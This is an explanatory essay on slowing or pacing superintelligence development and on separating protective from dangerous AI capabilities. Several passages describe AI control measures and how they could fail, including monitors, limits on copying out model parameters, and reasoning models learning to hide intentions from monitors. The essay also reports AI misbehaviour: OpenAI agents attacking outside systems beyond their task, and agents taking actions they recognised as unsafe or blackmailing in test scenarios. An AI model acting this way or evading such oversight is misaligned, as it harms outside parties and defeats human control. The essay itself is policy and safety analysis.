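The proof doesn't require the two-step program to be intelligent, so the theorem applies equally to phone apps, which, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, people use every day without any such guarantee. The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and they can design it to make that proof possible. They could also use a cautious checker that blocks whatever it can't prove safe. This would block some harmless programs too, so it wouldn't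 meet the paper's definition of containment, but it would still protect people.

The paper's comparison to busy beavers illustrates the difference. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and no general method can identify them all. In 2021, about 40 candidates with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

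Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. The objection is serious in practice, because nobody can define harm precisely or prove much about a large neural network. But it concerns present methods, and they acknowledge that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate. If the theorem did rule out a safe superintelligence, it would support a permanent ban rather than a delay, since it would still hold after any delay.

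### An international halt

Supporters of an international halt need only believe that nobody is close to building safe superintelligence, not that it is impossible. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), contains a draft treaty to prevent this.

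Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it behaves as they want, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest problems may appear only when AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

People who favour stopping or slowing first don't expect better defences to be enough. Defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical infrastructure, but AI might be able to attack it before they finish. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapon, and one that nobody could defend against would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also argue that early systems used to automate alignment research may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous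 to rely on.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join later. Its main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025.

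Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit, so someone with a small private cluster couldn't train a banned model quickly.

Limits on computing power become weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, or a 243-fold reduction, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations, too small to need monitoring, could match what 10²⁴ achieves now. The agreement would therefore also ban or control research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and training spread across many locations.

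People could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility.

The halt would continue until it was safe to resume, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need to have a record of solving problems over many years and to broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and any further development would happen in a globally monitored project. MIRI wants people to use the time to research safe designs, make critical infrastructure more resilient and strengthen international coordination.

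Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the monitoring powers. The halt would also slow the development of some of the protective tools that Forethought wants, since many of them improve as general-purpose models do. The political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, so Scher and colleagues would begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and sharing information.

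### Enhancing human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's best researchers are clever enough to solve alignment, even with decades to work on it. They would stop AI development, find ways to raise human intelligence, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith calls this "pause and enhance".

Carlsmith expects human enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. Researchers would have to make the enhancement work, create enhanced people, and wait for them to do the alignment research at the speed of human thought. An alternative is to copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail to preserve its abilities and motives. Such copies could think faster and work in large numbers, but Carlsmith believes the technology is still far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger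 effort could make a major difference. Advanced AI could also help, but slow biological experiments would still delay the work.

Enhancing human intelligence raises a similar alignment problem, because much cleverer people might also seek power. Carlsmith adds that the enhanced people would probably have to experiment on advanced AI eventually, with many of the same risks.

The idea came up again in a discussion of *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. One commenter argued that if everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower, people would probably never notice the danger from superintelligence, so if everyone's IQ were 45 points higher, people might find solutions that nobody can currently see. One of the plan's authors replied that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster, and thought it almost impossible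 to raise everyone's intelligence that much within 30 years.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a middle course between stopping AI for decades and letting competing companies set the pace. It describes in detail a scenario in which the US government makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

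The United States and China would first agree to share control of the supply of new AI chips and to find the existing ones. They would move the chips into data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

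Companies would also have to publish their AI research, including how they design and train their models. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, use each other's safety methods and check what values a company was giving its AI. Customers' conversations and the trained parameters of the best models would stay private. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes two reasons for keeping the parameters private. A secret project could use them to build superintelligence quickly, and terrorists could remove a model's safeguards and ask it to design biological weapons.

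The plan calls for this rather than a complete halt, on the expectation that any halt would collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If a halt broke down, the race would resume with better chips, perhaps during a political crisis. The plan therefore uses the agreement to make progress in stages while it lasts.

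| Time in the scenario | Most capable AI allowed | What people need before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the deal | Existing models, with no new training | A working inspection system |
| Early 2030s | Models below a limit that both countries raise together | Data centres that expert-level AI couldn't escape |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | AI at the level of the best human experts | Strong evidence that this AI is fully aligned |
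| From about 2040 | The same AI, now with final control over weapons such as nuclear missiles | An alignment method that would work for superintelligence |

At the expert level, people would at first depend on control, meaning precautions that should work even if an AI system is misaligned. The data centre's connection to the outside world would be so slow that copying out the system's parameters would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor the system and report anything suspicious to humans. Human experts would attack the defences to find weaknesses, with help from AI systems trained to misbehave.

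Researchers would use this period to make expert-level AI honest and cooperative. They would then put billions of copies to work on alignment, aiming for designs that people could understand or even prove safe. This is the main protective work the plan makes time for. The AI would also give governments better forecasts and advice, and help defend against biological weapons.

Astral Codex Ten describes the pause at expert level as lasting about ten years, although the scenario's dates leave only about five. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo says that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He doubts that humans alone could solve it in a decade, but finds it plausible that the work would take a few years with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

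The stock of chips would be much larger by the time the agreement collapsed, if it did. If either country kept its new chips, the next race could go faster than the one the agreement had stopped. Under the plan, China would therefore build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, the United States could move to seize China's centres, and China would destroy the chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

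The commitment to open research also drew criticism. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that someone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. Many past breakthroughs, including the design behind today's language models, spread because their inventors published them. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy could be unstable too, because if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

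Kokotajlo and his coauthors give their plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve without necessarily stopping.

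Amodei gives two reasons for writing in September. The first is that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents caused little damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group that was similarly misaligned could take over much of the internet.

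His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to use the time gained by slowing down mainly for alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour in real systems, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues at MIRI conclude from the same progress that development should stop well before dangerous capabilities appear, because nobody can reliably predict when they will.

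Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed laws for the leading companies. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and outside experts would test the model. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

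During the 90-day wait, researchers could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

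Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If the company maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to gain about two weeks on the first of the same two milestones and four weeks on the second. Delaying the initial training of a new model by six weeks, while other research continued, would gain only two or three days.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. He expects safe superintelligence to need many years of extra work, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A slowdown could gain somewhat more than six months if, as Kokotajlo argues, much Chinese progress builds on American progress. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible,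 to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Rules like these also need a way to measure how capable a model is. Amodei's waiting period applies only to a much more capable model, and Plan A sets a capability limit that both countries raise together.

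One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it always gave the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better predictor has a lower score.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

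### What restraint can achieve and how it can backfire

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks restraint is worth serious effort even if it gains only a few years. A company can slow down on its own if it is ahead, or it can leave the race and publish its safety research, but neither stops its competitors. National regulation could restrain all the companies in a country by requiring each to convince an independent body that its next system is safe. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, but less so than about international restraint.

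Delay also has a cost, because people go on dying of things that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom, who in 2002 wanted superintelligence to arrive early, published a new analysis in 2026 that considers only people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises it, they would generally benefit from a delay of at most a few years. The initial danger matters less than how fast it falls. Roughly, another year is worthwhile if

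fall in AI risk during the year > other risks during the year

Carlsmith estimates that the average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and that humanity has about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If a year of research cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 18%, that reduction would easily outweigh either risk. But if a later year cut it only from 2% to 1.95%, waiting would add more risk than it removed. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight than Bostrom's analysis does, and expects the safety gains from at least a few years of delay to outweigh the added risks. He warns against demanding formal proof of safety before resuming, because the other risks would continue in the meantime.

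Better algorithms limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If a hidden project has a fraction *f* of a paused leader's computing power, it would catch up in

8 × log₂(1 / *f*) months

With 10% of the leader's computing power, that takes a little over two years, and with 1%, about four and a half. With Plan A's missing 1.5%, it would take about four years, much less than the decade Plan A predicts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in Plan A the leaders keep advancing and both countries try to slow work on algorithms. But they suggest that finding the chips isn't enough. Monitoring ideas is much harder, and Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to do it with high confidence would itself be dangerous. He therefore thinks a broad coalition could probably hold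 a pause for a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

Rival countries also need a way to approve further progress. A US company can show its secrets to a US regulator, as aircraft makers do, and still compete. But if Chinese officials had to judge whether an American system was safe, the United States would expect American methods to reach Chinese developers. Plan A avoids this problem by making the research public, but Carlsmith expects that it would be hard to persuade whichever country is ahead to agree.

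He worries most that restraint could concentrate power. To enforce a slowdown, governments might merge all advanced AI development into one project, or let one country become strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else. Restraint could also help authoritarian states catch up with democracies. A badly designed slowdown might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. And if unused advances piled up during a pause, society might have to absorb them all at once afterward. Some of these dangers also exist without restraint, since a company that won the race could gain enormous power.

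Carlsmith argues that people worried about AI should not work only on a ban. If a pause is likely to fail eventually, they need to learn how to build safer systems before it does, so he would use the time mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI. An agreement to pause would have to leave enough computing power for that research. It would also need rules about which experiments to allow, because studying how a model works can reveal ways to make it more capable.

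## Whether protective and dangerous capabilities can be separated

Deciding which safety experiments to allow during a pause is one case of a wider problem. Anyone who wants to develop technologies in a safer order has to predict which ones will be protective, and then advance those without also advancing the dangerous ones. Critics doubt that people can do either reliably.

### Telling which technologies are protective

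Nielsen accepts that existing technologies are often easy to classify. Flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering clearly reduce risk. But supporters of differential technological development want to guide investment in new technologies, whose long-run effects are much harder to foresee.

One of his examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. During the Cold War, each superpower held back from attacking partly because the other could strike back. A country with a working shield would have less to fear from retaliation, so this seemingly defensive technology might make it more willing to strike first. The Soviet Union might also have done something rash in response.

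Vaccines look safer, but a government could vaccinate its own people and deny the vaccine to an enemy. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, though he can imagine exceptions, such as a vaccine that a country develops as part of a biological weapons programme.

People disagree more about brain–computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine. Some hope these interfaces will improve human thinking enough for people to keep up with a superintelligence. But a company or government might use the same connection to influence or dominate users. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) concludes that such interfaces might help against an out-of-control AI system and still make the world more dangerous by creating new kinds of misuse.

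Nielsen reports that well-informed people often tell him it is obvious whether such a technology is protective or dangerous, but they disagree about which it is. Opinions also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the protective technologies, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence developed early, as protection against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether people simply classify technologies according to whichever danger they are hearing most about.

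As a partial remedy, he proposes that independent reviewers with different backgrounds keep re-evaluating each line of work. He suggests that prediction markets and historical studies of technologies with surprising effects might help. Repeated review works well when harm appears gradually and funders can change course. For example, a funder could stop supporting brain–computer interfaces if employers began using them to monitor staff, but it couldn't take back what the researchers had already published.

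Nielsen's objection is strongest against protections that one side can keep to itself. A missile shield, for example, emboldens its owner, whereas air disinfection seems hard to turn into a threat.

### When one technology brings on another

Developing a technology that is correctly classified as protective can still lead to a dangerous one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called two technologies coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The second may be a necessary step towards the first or an obvious application of it.

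His main example is brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, which Carlsmith also considered as a route to enhanced researchers. Some people would prefer it to AI because a copied person should have familiar human motives. To make the copy, researchers would have to scan a brain in great detail and model how its cells work. Long before they finished, they might learn some of the brain's methods for learning and reasoning. AI developers could then use those methods in a machine without human motives.

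Bostrom worried that this brain-inspired AI could arrive before the first complete emulation, and that it might be less safe than the AI that people would otherwise have built. Its developers could copy useful parts of the brain without understanding why they work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 30% if ordinary AI does, and 50% if brain-inspired AI does. Without a special effort, ordinary AI comes first. A large emulation project would have a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead. The total risk with the project is

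0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%

The project aims at emulation, the safest of the three technologies, but still raises the risk from 30% to 34%. If its chance of success were 60%, the risk would fall to 26%. So people need to know both that emulation is safer and how likely the work is to produce something else first.

### Spillover from safety research

AI safety research has a similar problem, because methods for making AI systems behave well often make them more useful too. When protective work advances a dangerous technology, the advance is called spillover.

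The best-known case is training with human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, over many pairs. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. People tend to prefer answers that avoid harm, but also answers that do what they asked. Fortune (2022) covered OpenAI's use of the method on InstructGPT, an early model, as a story about alignment. The same kind of training later helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that companies could sell.

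Pachocki is now trying to direct OpenAI's automated research towards alignment. He writes that the company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and that human feedback was key to training early AI assistants.

His other example runs in the opposite direction. Researchers built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to make AI more capable. The written reasoning also gave people something to monitor. If developers reward only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. Further progress is now weakening this protection, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing it out.

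Pachocki's account is good evidence that the two kinds of progress have been linked in practice, at least at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they have to be. A company that sells AI has good reasons to choose safety research that also improves its products, and other researchers could choose differently.

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Jan Leike, who was leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said he expected AI to get very good at designing and running machine-learning experiments whatever safety researchers did. He suggested that they avoid duplicating what others would do anyway and concentrate on automating the rest of alignment research, such as deciding which experiments would help people understand a model's internal workings. But an AI with good judgement about safety experiments would probably also have good judgement about capability experiments.

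### Does safety improve with capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such questions by measurement. They suspected that many AI safety tests actually measured general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety.

The researchers took 26 chat models and 12 tests of capability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

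| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that evaluators prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts by users to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

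For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Roughly half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability.

A safety property can appear tied to general capability because of how it is measured. Suppose one model is 60% confident in its answers and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are equally well calibrated, because their confidence matches how often they are right. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so it would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between models' accuracy and their performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone.

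The results also suggest spending money on safety problems that do not improve as models become more capable. A safety property that improves with capability will probably improve without dedicated work, so working on it speeds up that improvement only a little. Flattery and knowledge of weapons both increased as models became more capable, so reducing them needed separate work.

But a correlation across models can't show what a particular technique does. If a new method makes a given model more honest without making it more capable, that is progress on safety, even if more capable models also tend to be more honest. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant in this way, but find that people often ignore such norms in practice.

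Later studies of AI agents found no consistent relationship between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and they couldn't tell whether the change was real.

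The developer seemed to matter more. After adjusting for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in results on the blackmail test and more than half on a test of resistance to misuse. These figures are imprecise because each developer contributed only a few models, but they suggest that companies can make models safer or less safe at a similar level of capability.

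Comparisons of older and newer models support the same conclusion. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared successive models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, and Grok's rose by 23 percentage points. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how AI handles human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

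Research on AI agents suggests that safety doesn't improve automatically with capability, but that it can be improved separately. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of this research, training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements would have. Telling an agent to be careful does less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety instructions typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%, and that agents often recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

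### How closely skills rise together

MacAskill's plan to allow helpful AI while restricting automated AI research requires a different kind of separation, between skills. Across today's leading models, most skills improve together.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of leading models on 12 tests of professional work, science, programming and other subjects. The average correlation between two tests was 0.79. Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics is therefore likely to beat them at programming too.

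This is partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu estimated that one general factor accounted for about 75% of what the tests had in common, and about 60% after he adjusted for release dates. But models do have different strengths, and Zhu could usually predict a model's score on one test more accurately with several factors than with one. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI identified a possible second factor. Models that score high on it do well at acting as agents and less well at vision and perhaps mathematics.

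Companies trained nearly all of the models behind these correlations to be good at everything, so the correlations don't show that specialized models are impossible. A protein-structure predictor, for example, is very good at one task and can't write code. The correlations are more of a problem for people who want a general-purpose model that lacks one dangerous ability.

### HAWK: one skill for attack and defence

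Sometimes the protective skill and the dangerous one are the same. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years.

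HAWK disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise the original grid. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a group of AI agents found such a symmetry, designed an attack and tested it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

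For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. They withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery protected future users and harmed no one. If a criminal had found the weakness first and kept it secret until banks adopted HAWK, the same mathematics could have helped the criminal forge signatures.

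The designers' account makes the AI's contribution look smaller. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the cryptographer Daan van Gent says that he and a colleague had been one modest step from finding the attack. A human reached similar results later the same week. AI may therefore have led to this discovery only slightly sooner. The case still shows that finding a flaw can be protective or dangerous, depending on who finds it and whether anyone already relies on the system. Anthropic warns that many ciphers now in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and people can't withdraw those quickly.

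### Holding one skill back

Ordinary software security raises the same problem. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned to break into software through general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, without being explicitly trained to do so, and that the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. The company first offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

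Anthropic then tried to limit this ability in models meant for wider release. ITPro reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged that the model was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity. That looks like a modest success, although nobody can say how good the model would have been at cybersecurity without the effort.

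Anthropic withheld training focused on cybersecurity from Claude Opus 5, released in July, as it had with Opus 4.8, but the model's cybersecurity abilities rose anyway. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of tests, and the company's stronger Mythos 5 model found them in 80%. Opus 5 turned its findings into working attacks in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Defenders need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so a model that is better at finding flaws than exploiting them helps defenders more. This advantage may not last, because attackers could write the exploit themselves or use another model for that step. The gap in exploiting flaws might also close as general models improve, as the gap in finding them nearly has.

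Developers who can't separate a model's protective skills from its dangerous ones can still restrict how it is used. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks it from searching compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This restriction is sensible for commercial software but gives less protection to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It also works only while the developer controls access to the model.

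### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An open-weight model needs protection that still works once the developer no longer controls the model. If the developer only trains it to refuse dangerous requests, the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who downloads it can train it further until it stops refusing. Removing dangerous documents before training is more thorough, so that the model never learns what they contain.

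In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. On unrelated subjects, these models performed as well as models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models given safeguards after ordinary training.

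So filtering can make dangerous knowledge hard to restore, though a determined group with enough data and computing power could probably still do it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, which is simpler than restoring the knowledge. A more capable model might also work out missing facts from the biology it had learned, as Drexler feared when he proposed keeping AI systems ignorant.

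Filtering therefore suits dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as laboratory methods for altering a particular virus. It would do much less to prevent an attack like the one on HAWK, which came from published research and general mathematical ability. A developer who tried to prevent such an attack by filtering would have to give up much of what makes the model useful.

### Weighing protection against faster AI progress

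Even when people can't completely separate a protective technology from dangerous progress, it may still do more good than harm. For AI applications, Forethought's Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose comparing the benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if people didn't build it and advanced AI arrived later as a result.

In a simple version, the project is worthwhile if

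*B* > *m* × *v*

where *B* is the reduction in risk from having the application sooner, *m* is the number of months by which it brings advanced AI forward, and *v* is the reduction in risk that one more month of preparation would provide. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each month of preparation lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

| Project | Benefit, in points | Months lost | Cost, in points | Net effect on safety |
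|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation tool | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | +0.28 |
| Automated researcher for any AI research | 1.0 | 8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Automated researcher reserved for safety | 1.5 | 2 | 0.4 | +1.1 |

The negotiation tool passes easily because Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect such tools to have very little effect on AI progress. They might speed up AI research slightly by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, but they might also slow it by drawing talented people away.

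An automated researcher is much harder to judge because its methods can spread from one kind of research to another. In the second row, the company uses the researcher wherever it helps most, and the lost preparation outweighs the benefit to safety. In the third row, the company reserves the researcher for safety research, and only some of the methods spread.

The answer also depends on what others are doing. If a rival would release an equivalent system a month later, building it first can't shorten preparation by eight months, but most of the benefit disappears too. People who think an extra month is worth much more or much less than 0.2 points will also reach different conclusions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this disagreement, but argue that whatever one's view of faster AI, there will be some applications whose benefits outweigh the downsides. They also expect the world to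 lose more by forgoing AI applications as AI comes to drive more of what matters.

The two automated researchers in the table could be the same system. They differ in how the company uses its chips and whether it publishes or sells what it learns. The company could change either decision as soon as a competitor caught up.

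## Whether a head start for defenders becomes protection

When a developer can't separate a protective skill from a dangerous one, it can still give defenders access first. The best real-world test of this so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software.

### What the defenders received

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model works. Given a program and a short instruction, it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack). This used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

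Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could solve 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

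On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

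Two groups got no head start. Anthropic already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and often earn a reward for each one they find, had to use public models.

In October, Anthropic expanded a separate programme that gives vetted security professionals newer models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access. In a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for people with defensive access, and none for people authorised to carry out practice attacks.

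### From a flaw to an installed fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what happens to a flaw in one of them:

1. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. They check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, the people (usually volunteers) who look after the software.
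3. The maintainers write a fix, called a patch. For a serious flaw this took two weeks on average.
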